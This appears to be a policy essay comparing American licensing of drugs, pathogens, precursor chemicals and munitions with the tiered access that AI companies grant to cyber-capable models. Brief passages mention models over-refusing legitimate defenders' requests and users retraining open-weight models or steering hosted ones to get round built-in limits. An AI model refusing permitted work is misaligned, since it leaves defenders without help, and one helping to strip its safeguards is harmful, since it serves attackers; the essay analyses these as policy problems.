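# Licensing users of dangerous goods as a model for access to cyber-capable AI: controlled drugs, select agents, precursor chemicals and munitions

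## Licensing users instead of banning items: four American regimes

Under user licensing, a government permits particular people or institutions to hold or use a restricted thing and forbids everyone else to do so. American federal law applies this approach to morphine, the bacterium that causes anthrax, some chemicals used to make methamphetamine, and guided missiles. A complete ban on morphine, by contrast, would take it from hospitals as well as from dealers.

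A recent change in marijuana law shows how licensing users works. A rule in the Federal Register (2026), in force since April 28, 2026, created an expedited registration for companies that already hold a state medical marijuana licence. They register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which enforces federal drug law. A company that registers no longer breaks federal law by producing or selling medical marijuana under its state licence, but a person who grows the same plant without registration still commits a federal crime.

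AI models that can find software flaws or write working attacks on them well enough to matter to attackers and defenders raise the same question of who may use them. Companies that sell these cyber-capable models already sort customers into access tiers, which set what each customer may do after the company checks who they are and what work they do. The older regimes have sorted people for decades under laws backed by prison terms, so there is a record of the burdens this imposes and how much gets past the controls.

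### The statutes and what prompted them

Congress passed the Controlled Substances Act in 1970. Drug use had climbed through the 1960s, and in 1969 the Supreme Court, in *Leary v. United States*, had overturned a conviction under the tax statute that the federal government had used to police marijuana since 1937. The new Act replaced that statute and various others with a single list. It sorts drugs into five schedules, from Schedule I (high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use, such as heroin) down to Schedule V (some codeine cough syrups). Nearly everyone in the lawful supply chain except the patient must register with the DEA. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Drug Enforcement Administration’s Registration Process for Medical Practitioners* (2026), registrants include importers, exporters, manufacturers, distributors, health professionals who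 prescribe, administer or dispense drugs, and pharmacies that fill prescriptions. The audit counts over 1.9 million medical practitioners and puts growth in all registrants at 3 percent a year, or about 66,000, which implies a total of about 2.2 million.

The rules on pathogens began with a mail order in 1995, when Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with ties to white supremacists, bought plague bacteria from a commercial culture collection in Maryland. No law forbade him to own them, so prosecutors charged him with fraud over the way he placed the order. Congress responded with the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996, which provided for a list of dangerous agents and required laboratories that shipped or received them to register. Laboratories that only kept a listed agent did not have to register. In the autumn of 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people. The USA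 PATRIOT Act of that year named categories of people who may not have access to listed agents, and the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002 extended registration to possession and use. *Catching bugs*, an Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) study of the resulting programme (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023), describes the programme's rules as largely a reaction to terrorist incidents with known pathogens.

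The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture's inspection service jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program (FSAP). A select agent is a pathogen or toxin on the US list of those that could severely threaten people, animals or plants, such as ricin or the virus that causes foot-and-mouth disease. The most dangerous are called Tier 1 agents. The institution must register, and each person who will have access must also pass an FBI records check. At the end of 2024 the programme had 230 registered institutions and 8,902 approved people.

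Drug precursors, lawful chemicals that can be used to make illegal drugs, came under federal control in 1988. American companies had been exporting solvents and reagents that ended up in South American cocaine laboratories, and laboratories at home were turning other chemicals into methamphetamine. The Chemical Diversion and Trafficking Act required firms to identify their customers, keep records of large sales and report suspicious ones. A 1993 amendment added registration with the DEA. The early rules largely exempted finished medicines, so people making methamphetamine at home extracted pseudoephedrine from cold tablets bought in shops. The Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005, signed in March 2006, moved those tablets behind the counter. Buyers need no licence, but they must show identification and sign a log, and the law limits how much they can buy. The shop must certify to the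 DEA that it has trained its staff. This regime therefore licenses the wholesale trade and rations sales to the public. The list of controlled chemicals is still growing. Anyone handling P2P methyl glycidic acid, another methamphetamine ingredient, has had to register since May 4, 2026, according to a summary in PolicyRisk's *DEA Seeks to Permanently Schedule Four Dangerous Synthetics*.

Unlike the other three regimes, the arms regime mainly controls exports. American weapons sales abroad had grown several-fold in the early 1970s, and Congress passed the Arms Export Control Act in 1976 to get notice of large deals and a chance to stop them. The State Department carries out the Act through the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), as the Congressional Research Service's *Transfer of Defense Articles* (2026) explains. The US Munitions List, part of ITAR, names the controlled articles,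 services and "technical data", such as the design information for a weapon. A company that makes or exports listed items registers every year. It then applies for a licence or other approval to send them abroad, unless an exemption applies. Officials may check the foreign customer before deciding whether to approve the application, approve it with conditions, return it for correction or refuse it. In fiscal year 2025, authorisations under this system totalled $226.8 billion.

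Registration under ITAR is therefore weaker than registration with the DEA. It confers no right to export, as the Directorate of Defense Trade Controls, the State Department office in charge, has told companies; it is only a precondition for a licence. The State Department's *30-Day Notice of Proposed Information Collection* (2025) estimates, for paperwork purposes, that 15,200 respondents file the registration form, up from the 14,800 the department had assumed before. Most are presumably companies, with many employees working under one registration. For arms brokers, who arrange sales for others, LexBlog (2026) states that the duty to register falls on the company and not on each employee.

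| Regime | List | Who holds the permission | Size of the licensed population | Maximum prison term for acting without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled drugs | Schedules I to V | Prescribers, pharmacies, researchers, manufacturers, distributors, importers, exporters | About 2.2 million DEA registrants | 20 years for distributing most Schedule I or II drugs; life for large quantities |
| Select agents | Select agents and toxins, with Tier 1 as the strictest group | Institutions, and each person with access | 230 institutions and 8,902 people (end of 2024) | 5 years for unregistered possession; 10 years for a person in a barred category |
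| Precursors | List I and List II chemicals | Distributors, importers and exporters of List I chemicals; retailers certify themselves | A small part of the DEA total | 4 years for distributing a List I chemical unregistered; 20 years if the seller knows it will become a drug |
| Munitions | US Munitions List | Manufacturers, exporters and brokers, with further approval for exports | About 15,200 (estimate) | 20 years, and a fine of up to $1 million, for each wilful violation |

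The prison terms are the maximums under federal law, set by sections 841 and 843 of Title 21 for drugs and chemicals, section 175b of Title 18 for pathogens, and section 2778 of Title 22 for arms. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General groups precursor chemical firms with hospitals, drug manufacturers and others, and that whole group paid only a little over 2 percent of the DEA's registration fees between 2022 and 2024.

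The number of registrants differs far more between the regimes than the penalties do. The DEA has more than 9,000 registrants for every institution registered with FSAP. FSAP staff carried out 196 inspections in 2024, nearly one per institution, whereas the DEA plans no routine investigations of medical practitioners. Anyone who proposes "a licence" for cyber-capable models has to say which kind of scheme they mean. A scheme for two hundred security laboratories could copy FSAP quite closely, but one for every programmer who tests code for flaws would look more like the DEA's and have similarly thin supervision.

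### Why cyber-capable models invite the comparison

Defending software and attacking it involve much of the same work. Someone protecting a hospital's records system looks for a flaw and often writes an exploit, code that takes advantage of the flaw, to prove that the flaw is real and worth fixing. An attacker looks for the same flaw and writes the same exploit, but uses it to break in instead of reporting the flaw to the software's maker. The text of the two requests may give a model no way to tell them apart. If it refuses both, the hospital stays exposed to anyone who finds the flaw by other means.

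A ban on cyber-capable AI would restrict both attackers and defenders, but it would probably restrict defenders more, since attackers are most willing to use a stolen or foreign model. The pathogen regime rests on similar reasoning. The Federal Select Agent Program credits research on select agents with better detection, treatment and prevention of disease, and much of that research requires the organism itself. In both fields, whether a use is good or bad depends mostly on the person and their purpose, which gives regulators a reason to examine the person.

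The US government has already applied export law to such models. *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on July 1, 2026 that the government would lift controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, and that users could expect them back once the Commerce Department gave permission. Commerce runs the export rules for goods with both civilian and military uses, a parallel regime to ITAR. Export rules normally sort recipients by nationality, destination and end use, but these controls left users waiting for the models to return, which is closer to a product recall than to a licence.

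How much a licence can control depends on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on the provider's computers, and users receive only its output over a network. The provider can ask users for identification before giving them access, monitor what they do, and close their accounts. Anyone can download an open-weights model's weights, the trained numbers that determine its behaviour, and run the model without the developer. Khawam (2026) says in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish the weights, though he thinks export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

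Toby Shevlane of the University of Oxford set out the theory behind the hosted arrangement in *Structured Access* (2022). He observes that a trained model is both a file that people can copy and a tool that they can use, so a developer can let people use the tool while keeping the file. He calls this structured access, and it needs two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from altering the system, or building a copy, to get round the use controls. A developer who publishes the weights gives up the second kind, and the first then fails too, because users can retrain the model to remove its built-in limits.

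Use controls can be part of the software or of the procedure around it. Shevlane gives the example of a developer who does not want a language model to make medical diagnoses. The developer could remove medical text from the training data, which would weaken the model for everybody, or could leave the model unchanged and refuse customers who want it for diagnosis. The second method is effectively user licensing, with a company as the licensing authority. Shevlane finds a precedent in biology, where firms that synthesize DNA to order have to screen the orders in case a customer is making a weapon.

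Shevlane argues that publishing less know-how cannot prevent misuse without also preventing legitimate use, because anyone who knows enough to use a technology well also knows enough to misuse it. Microsoft researchers, for example, released DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were sometimes offensive, without the last piece of code that produces text. Users either could not get replies from it or found substitute code online and had the whole system. Published information also spreads and cannot be taken back, whereas a provider that hosts its model can withdraw a capability as soon as it proves dangerous.

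The argument has a gap for cyber work, because the tool's output can itself be dangerous know-how. A user who obtains a working exploit still has it after the provider closes the account. Structured access protects the model and so limits who can use it to produce new exploits, but it does much less to control exploits that users already have.

Shevlane leaves legal licences out of his discussion, though he acknowledges that governments could regulate access decisions or that developers could delegate them. The four regimes show how such decisions are made when the criteria for access are set by statute rather than by a company's terms of service.

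### The user, the product and the developer

"Licensing AI" can mean approving the product, licensing the developer or licensing the user, and a painkiller such as oxycodone is subject to all three kinds of control. The Food and Drug Administration approved the drug for sale after judging it safe and effective. The DEA registers the factory that makes it, which corresponds to licensing an AI developer, and the doctor who prescribes it, which corresponds to licensing a user. A government could adopt any one of these controls without the others, since registering a doctor does not settle whether a drug should be on the market, and a drug can be on the market even though most people may not dispense it.

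Most proposals for licensing AI would license the developer or the product. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal memorandum, considers how the US government might use its existing powers to track and license the hardware for advanced models and the creation and dissemination of those models. It ranks the select-agent laws among the less promising of those powers. Because that ranking is about how far existing statutes reach, it is weak evidence about whether Congress could write a new statute with the same design.

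Anderson-Samways and Acharya, who wrote the first detailed comparison between FSAP and AI regulation, were also thinking of developers. They consider the programme a good precedent for licensing AI, largely because it covers research and development as well as the finished product. FSAP can be read as licensing either users or developers, since the same registration covers a scientist who uses a pathogen by growing it and one who develops something new by altering it. With AI, the developer and the user are usually different organisations, as when a bank's security team uses a model that Anthropic trained. A lesson from FSAP about licensing developers therefore does not necessarily apply to licensing users.

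Work from the autumn of 2026 still mostly concerns models and their release. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, calls the framework that followed Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 a de facto licensing system for models. Such a system is closest to product approval, although the administration had not published the framework and Conner could not say which models it covered. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any regime that licenses model weights should include free-speech protections, whether or not weights turn out to count as speech. His concern applies most strongly where a licence would stop someone from publishing. A rule about who may log in to a hosted model interferes with publication less directly, which is one practical advantage of licensing users.

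Licensing only customers also misses a developer's own staff, who can use a model before any customer has applied for it. Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must cover risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases. FSAP covers internal use because possession alone triggers the duty to register. A laboratory that never ships a vial still needs a registration, and its own scientists still need the FBI check. Under a similar statute, the AI company itself would be the first to register.

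## How access to cyber-capable models is tiered today

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google decide who may use their most capable models to find and exploit software flaws, and no statute governs whom they accept. They built their access systems in about eight months, partly because their safeguards were hindering customers. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were running into high refusal rates as the companies tried to help them without also helping criminals. Access tiers ease this problem by relaxing refusals only for customers the company has checked.

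### From a short list of partners to open applications

OpenAI was the first to introduce tiered access, with Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. When GPT-5.5 was its main model, OpenAI had three tiers. Ordinary users had standard safeguards, verified defenders had more permissive ones, and a smaller group could use GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version built for authorised attacks. In an example OpenAI published, an ordinary user who asked for an exploit for a publicly known flaw received a risk warning and a link to join the programme.

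Anthropic began by choosing the users itself. Through Project Glasswing, it offered its unreleased Claude Mythos model to selected firms on April 7 so that they could prepare their defences (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*). The first group had roughly 50 partners, according to The Context's *Project Glasswing is about cyber operations, not offense demos* (2026). By early June it had grown to about 200 organisations in more than 15 countries, as eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners* reported. Other security teams could apply to the separate Cyber Verification Program, which had a single level and covered only the Opus and Sonnet models.

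Anthropic set out its plan to widen access in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (August 2026). The company sees the most risk when users can prompt the model directly, because a malicious user can try to steer it towards an attack. A customer who receives only a finished patch or a security alert can do much less harm. Anthropic therefore put Mythos 5 inside products first, including its own code scanner. In October it opened direct access to Mythos models through the Cyber Verification Program, which now has three tiers. Glasswing members move into the top tier and need no new approval for the models they already use.

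### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

All three tiers include the same models, according to Anthropic's guide for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). The tiers differ in how much security work a customer can do before triggering a safeguard. Nobody needs a tier to review code, patch known flaws or sort through security alerts.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
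|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, building detection tools, confirming that reported flaws are real | Authorised penetration testing, imitating known attackers, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
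| Approved users | No default limit; an individual's access covers that person only | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Evidence | Verified identity and a description of the work | Also proof of a security programme or of standing as a testing firm | Also authority to test such systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access does not allow |
| Security controls | Multi-factor login; API keys replaced every seven days | Phishing-resistant login, weekly key replacement, company accounts and devices, outbound network controls, background checks | The same, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
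| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, at present longer | None |

A penetration test is an attack that a system's owner has authorised to find its weak points. A red team does similar work while imitating a real adversary. An API key is a password that one program uses to reach another, so an outsider who stole one could use the model as if they were the customer. From December 15, 2026, Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived keys even for Defense Access and require a form of login that a fake website cannot capture.

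Specialized Access, the top tier, is for a narrow group of customers who test systems that Anthropic says include flight operating systems, power grids and the networks that move money between banks. Running a power grid does not by itself qualify a company, and Anthropic expects most infrastructure operators to use Defense Access. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access "in depth in collaboration with the US government". It does not name any agency in its guide or explain who decides if Anthropic and the government disagree.

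Every tier prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops responding), physical damage, extortion, election interference, and any request with a stated malicious purpose. A team with permission to attack a grid's control system still may not use Claude to damage the grid. Approval affects only the cyber safeguards, so a Red Team customer faces the same limits on biology as anyone else.

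Anthropic keeps customers' data to look for misuse. The default period for Mythos models is 30 days, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, although some organisations are exempt. Amazon's Bedrock cloud service does not yet let Anthropic staff review automated safety flags, so only exempt customers can use the programme there.

An earlier version of the same guide, from October, listed Anthropic's reasons for turning organisations down: the nature of the work, Anthropic's ability to confirm who the applicant is, the tier requested, and whether the applicant's legal environment made diversion likely or could force the applicant to hand over access. Anthropic was more cautious with applicants that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because it judged that the capability was more likely to be passed on or put to another use. This criterion is unusual compared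 with the arms regime, in which armed forces are ordinary customers.

### A small testing firm applies

A two-year-old firm with six employees that sells penetration tests to local hospitals would need Red Team Access, because Defense Access does not cover penetration testing.

The firm's administrator first needs an account with Claude Enterprise or with Claude Console, which programmers use to connect their own software to the models. Anthropic's Team plan, the obvious choice for a small company, gives access only to the Defense Access tier. In Anthropic's Verification Portal, the administrator then chooses to verify as a business and gives the firm's legal name, address and registration number. Choosing "individual" would also limit the firm to Defense Access.

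The administrator then attests that the firm has the required security controls, including background checks. The firm arranges these checks itself, whereas for select agents the FBI checks each person's records.

Next comes evidence of professional standing. An established testing firm needs only one proof in its own name. It might have a recent credit for finding a flaw listed in the CVE catalogue, the public register of known software flaws, or it might hold an accreditation such as CREST. The six-person firm has nothing of the kind, so it must supply all of the following:

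- a business registration at least one year old;
- public information about its testing services;
- at least two testers with offensive security certificates;
- a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months.

Anthropic wants links it can check independently, and usually will not accept a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot. Meeting the listed requirements does not guarantee approval.

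The two-tester condition excludes most people who work alone. A freelancer with a registered business and a CVE credit in the business's name could still qualify. Others can apply for Defense Access as individuals, but they will not get a model that helps with a client's penetration test.

The administrator cannot edit or cancel the application after submitting it. Anthropic aims to answer in two weeks but says that high demand is slowing reviews. If the firm already qualifies for Defense Access, it gets that tier while it waits. If Anthropic refuses the application, the firm can reapply after seven days.

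After approval, the administrator must still set up a separate workspace in Console, add the testers and turn on the tier. API keys must be off in that workspace, and only people on the team named in the application may join. Each administrator takes up one of the 75 places. An organisation that exceeds its limit loses access in all its workspaces until it is back under the limit.

The firm's first approval covers only its own code and systems and independent research such as bug bounties, in which software makers pay outsiders for reporting flaws. To use the model in client work, the firm must submit a separate application for each service. It registers its testing as a "managed service", describes who will operate the model and what clients will receive, and names a security contact and the company officer who signs off. It also accepts an addendum to its contract. Anthropic aims to decide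 in about a week.

The conditions follow from the August reasoning about direct access. The firm's own staff must run the model and review the results. A hospital receives the finished report and never sees raw output or writes a prompt. If the firm starts work for a client before the second approval, Anthropic can remove it from the programme.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI's programme, now called Daybreak, has had its two current levels since August. A filter outside the model may block a request, or the model may refuse it because OpenAI trained it to. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), Daybreak Blue removed the outside filter from GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's main general-purpose model. Daybreak Red gave access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained further to refuse less and perform better at some kinds of security work.

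OpenAI measured the difference on requests for advanced attack work, such as bypassing a login or linking several flaws into one exploit. Sol completed 1.5 percent of them with its ordinary safeguards and 2.0 percent with Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0 percent. In August, then, Blue access made almost no difference to this kind of work, and users needed Red access to get most of it done. OpenAI ran the test itself and included only the most sensitive requests, so it doesn't measure how much Blue access helps with analysing malware or responding to a break-in.

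The levels have become more complicated with each new model. OpenAI now relaxes refusals for Blue users on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but keeps standard safeguards on its newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, unless the customer has Red. Every Red organisation can use GPT-5.6-Cyber. Access to GPT-6 Cyber, the strongest specialised model, is in effect a third tier that OpenAI has not named. It needs a separate approval, and OpenAI accepts API requests for it only from internet addresses it has approved.

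Individuals can apply only for Blue, although a few hold Red as an exception. They must be at least 18, have a paid plan and pass an identity check. They also need a FIDO2 hardware key, a small physical device that stores a login secret that can't be copied. A passkey saved on a phone does not count. OpenAI first announced this rule for September 1 but later gave existing users until October 1. A user who no longer has a qualifying key on the account can lose access and may have to verify again.

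The individual route can be harsh. OpenAI says its support staff cannot overturn a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. The company also removed some Blue users after finding a technical fault in its verification process. It apologised and invited them to reapply, but did not promise to restore their access.

Organisations apply through an administrator, who may have to describe the organisation's security capabilities and planned work. OpenAI asks on its application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, whether the applicant is a government body or is working for one. It concedes there that its checks will not stop all misuse, and it uses them alongside other safeguards. A large contract does not guarantee approval. Approved users must turn Daybreak on before it applies to a request.

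A testing firm may find the rules on client work unclear. Its staff can test someone else's system with explicit permission, but they cannot extend Daybreak to customers or to "customer-facing workflows". OpenAI has a separate partner programme for that, which lets approved companies build the models into security products and managed services. Axios named Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks as examples, all far larger than the six-person firm.

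### Google's Fairwind Program

Google has an equivalent program with no published tiers. In July, Google DeepMind (2026) announced that it would limit Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber to governments and trusted partners. On September 2, Google launched the Fairwind Program around a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber. Flynn (2026), Google's vice president for security and privacy, reported more than 650 partners in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*. Governments, operators of critical infrastructure and large technology platforms get access first.

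Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes background checks on each organisation's security history and ethical conduct. An accepted organisation may give the model only to its internal security, incident response or penetration-testing teams, and must track which employees use it. It may not share or resell access. Permitted work includes authorised attack simulations, reverse engineering and malware analysis, for defence or academic research. Applications go through a customer's Google Cloud account team, so an independent researcher has no obvious way to apply.

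Google's process depends more on judgement than Anthropic's. Applicants to Anthropic can see in advance that two certified testers are enough and one is not, but Fairwind applicants cannot tell what record of ethical operations Google will accept.

### The legal basis

All three programmes grant access by contract. The customer accepts the company's terms, and the company can later withdraw access. Anthropic says it may review, narrow or withdraw access at any time, in its "sole discretion", if it sees activity that violates its policies. A firm that Anthropic turns down can reapply a week later. The DEA has much less freedom. Before it refuses or revokes a doctor's registration, it must generally give its reasons and offer a hearing, and the doctor can then go to court.

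The penalties differ as well. Selling morphine without a registration is a crime, but no federal statute makes it a crime to write an exploit with Claude on an access tier that doesn't allow it. The customer could lose the account and perhaps be sued for breach of contract. Breaking into someone else's computer is a crime with or without AI, and in June 2026 President Trump told the Attorney General to prioritize cases in which the offender used AI.

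That instruction is part of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which Trump signed on June 2. The order also requires a classified process for testing the cyber abilities of AI models, in which the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary framework for the companies that build these models. Under the framework, a developer could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could work with the government to choose those partners.

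Trump's order explicitly states that nothing in that part of it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing new models. The wording covers models and the companies that make them. The order does not mention a licence for users, so it neither creates one nor rules one out. Its closest equivalent is the joint choice of trusted partners, which depends on a developer agreeing to take part.

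Trump probably could not have ordered much more. A month earlier, Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, had looked for a law that would let a president force companies to submit models for review. They found no secure basis in the Defense Production Act, the law on emergency economic powers or the Communications Act of 1934, and recommended voluntary testing instead. The government soon used export control law, which was not on their shortlist.

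### The dispute over de facto licensing

On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by citizenship, so it shut off both models for everyone. On June 26, according to the law firm HSF Kramer, the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a limited set of vetted users. The department lifted the controls altogether on June 30.

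OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on June 26 too, but only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said the government had asked for the restriction. By July 8 the administration had cleared the company for a general launch.

Conner argues that these events amount to a licensing system. His fullest argument is in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article for the Center for American Progress, the think tank where he runs technology policy. He says that no single step creates such a system, but that the government now sets the standards for new models and decides who gets them early and when the public may have them. He worries most about favouritism. For example, an administration could secretly name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. Conner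 offers this as a hypothetical, and nobody has shown that it happened.

Others have reached similar conclusions with less alarm. HSF Kramer's lawyers accept that the framework is formally voluntary, but advise that a company that stays out seriously risks sudden export controls. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology calls the arrangement a "soft compliance system". In the Chinese news report *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), she said that once the White House sees a national security risk in a model, the company has no real room to refuse.

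The administration maintains that the framework is voluntary. A White House official said in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) that the framework had been finished on time and that talks were under way with many more companies than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Six developers later signed a four-point plan built on internal controls and independent audits, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (September 30). Duball took this as a sign that the United States would stick to self-regulation.

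The administration's account is hard to test while the framework is secret. Fortune (2026) reported in August that only the companies that may take part know the details. Sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but not open ones. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition from the left and the right wants the text released, and that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview.

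The critics have the stronger argument about June, because OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose two models to a government order and could hardly treat a request from the same government as optional. But most of what the critics describe is control over when a model is released.

The government came closer to licensing users when it allowed Mythos 5 back for a vetted group, but that restriction lasted four days. The GPT-5.6 preview lasted about two weeks. Officials reportedly approved its users one at a time, though OpenAI said only that it had shared the list. Specialized Access, by contrast, is a standing arrangement. A company that wants to use Claude to test attacks on a power grid must now pass a review in which the federal government takes part. No statute governs that review, and a rejected company has no right to a hearing. Anthropic's guide mentions no government role for the two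 lower tiers.

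## Drawing up the list and setting the tiers

Anthropic decided for itself which security work belongs in each of its three tiers. Officials who list drugs and pathogens have to apply criteria that Congress wrote, and an item's place on the list determines what its holders must do.

### Drug schedules

Under section 812 of Title 21, a drug's schedule depends on how likely people are to abuse it, whether American medicine accepts it as a treatment, and how safe or addictive it is. The duties in the table come from sections 826, 828 and 829 and from DEA regulations.

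| Schedule | Potential for abuse | Accepted medical use | Safety or dependence | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | High | None | No accepted safety even under medical supervision | No ordinary prescriptions; mainly for approved research; official order forms; production quotas; storage in a vault or safe |
| II | High | Yes, sometimes with severe restrictions | Severe dependence | Written or electronic prescription with no refills; order forms, quotas and storage as for Schedule I |
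| III | Lower than I and II | Yes | Moderate or low physical dependence, or high psychological dependence | Written or oral prescription; up to five refills in six months; ordinary invoices; storage in a locked cage |
| IV | Low compared with III | Yes | Limited compared with III | Almost the same as III |
| V | Low compared with IV | Yes | Limited compared with IV | Refills as the prescriber allows; pharmacists may sell some products without a prescription if they log the sale |

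The storage rules are those for manufacturers and distributors. PolicyRisk lists familiar drugs in the lower schedules, including ketamine and testosterone in Schedule III and Valium and Xanax in Schedule IV.

The schedules reflect medical use as well as danger. Fentanyl kills far more Americans than marijuana does, but it is in Schedule II because anaesthetists use it, while most marijuana is still in the stricter Schedule I. Some steps down the list change little. Pharmacies handle Schedule III and Schedule IV drugs in nearly the same way, and the main difference is the maximum prison sentence for dealing, which is ten years for most Schedule III drugs and five for Schedule IV.

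The DEA acts for the Attorney General in these decisions. Before it adds a drug or takes one off the list, it must consider eight factors, which appear in section 811 of the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*:

- the drug's actual or relative potential for abuse;
- scientific evidence of its effects on the body;
- the state of scientific knowledge about it;
- its history and current pattern of abuse;
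- how widespread, long-lasting and serious the abuse is;
- the risk to public health;
- how likely it is to cause dependence;
- whether it is an immediate precursor of a drug already on the list.

Congress did not assign weights to these factors or define "high potential for abuse" or "currently accepted medical use". Agencies have therefore reached different conclusions from the same facts. The DEA long applied strict tests for accepted medical use, but the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) set them aside when it re-examined marijuana.

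The DEA gathers data and then asks HHS for a written scientific and medical evaluation. The evaluation must cover pharmacology, the state of knowledge, public health, dependence and precursor status, plus any scientific questions raised by the three factors about abuse. HHS's scientific and medical findings bind the DEA, and if HHS recommends against controlling a drug, the DEA may not control it. Marks notes in an essay for the *Yale Law Journal*'s online forum that early drafts of the 1970 Act would have let the Attorney General decide alone.

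Once the DEA opens formal rulemaking, it must give findings from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) "significant deference" but is no longer bound by them, according to *DEA Cannabis Scheduling*, a page on an Iowa medical marijuana site. The DEA can skip both the findings and the HHS evaluation when a treaty requires the United States to control a drug.

The Trump administration used the treaty power in April 2026 to move some marijuana to a less restrictive schedule. The Justice Department (2026) announced that products approved by the Food and Drug Administration, and marijuana covered by a state medical licence, would go into Schedule III at once. Other marijuana stayed in Schedule I, so for now a plant's schedule can depend on its grower's licence. The DEA held a hearing on moving the remaining marijuana too, but Angell (2026) reported on November 6, in *DEA And Marijuana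 Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing*, that the judge had not yet decided.

Drug law also exempts some products that contain a listed drug. The Attorney General can exempt a mixture if its other ingredients remove the potential for abuse, or an industrial preparation if its packaging or additives do. Exclusions can also depend on concentration. In July 2026 the DEA announced that it would temporarily put 7-OH, a chemical in the kratom plant, into Schedule I but leave out the plant itself below set concentrations (Congressional Research Service, *Temporary Control of 7-Hydroxymitragynine (7-OH) and Related Substances*, 2026). A security product that runs a powerful model but gives customers only finished patches is somewhat like an exempt mixture, because customers cannot easily get at the dangerous ingredient, the model itself.

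Cyber-capable AI has no equivalent of the health department's role in drug control. Congress deliberately took the technical judgement about drugs away from law enforcement, but Executive Order 14409 gives the equivalent judgement about AI to the National Security Agency, which has its own interest in software flaws.

### Select agents, Tier 1 and toxin amounts

The U.S. Code's *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins* requires HHS to consider several criteria when listing pathogens and toxins, including the effect on people, how contagious the agent is and how it spreads, and whether drugs and vaccines work against it. HHS may add other criteria, including the needs of children and other vulnerable people.

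The Department of Agriculture applies similar criteria to animal and plant diseases. Since 2018, it has also had to consider whether listing an agent would hinder research on the disease so much that the harm would substantially outweigh the risk of leaving the agent off the list. A cyber rule could include the same test, which would require officials to estimate how many attacks a restriction would prevent and how many flaws defenders would miss because of it.

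Both departments must review their lists every two years. At the Department of Agriculture, a committee of government specialists recommends changes, and the department's inspection service, APHIS, proposes only those the committee supports. APHIS's *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002; Biennial Review and Republication* (2024) proposed removing five agents. One was African horse sickness virus, because it is hard to spread and an effective vaccine exists. Three others were species of *Brucella*, bacteria that cause disease in livestock, partly because modern farming limits their spread. APHIS had first asked the public about these removals in March 2020, nearly four years earlier.

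Regulators can therefore remove an agent from the list because defences have improved, even if the organism has not changed. The same reasoning would apply to software, since an exploit is much less dangerous once nearly everyone has patched the flaw it uses.

For years, laboratories had to protect every listed agent to much the same standard. In July 2010 President Obama ordered the departments to identify the agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and the most potential for mass casualties or devastating economic damage. These became Tier 1. His stated reasons were that security rules were not clearly based on risk and that the cost and complexity of compliance might discourage research. He also asked the departments to consider shortening the list.

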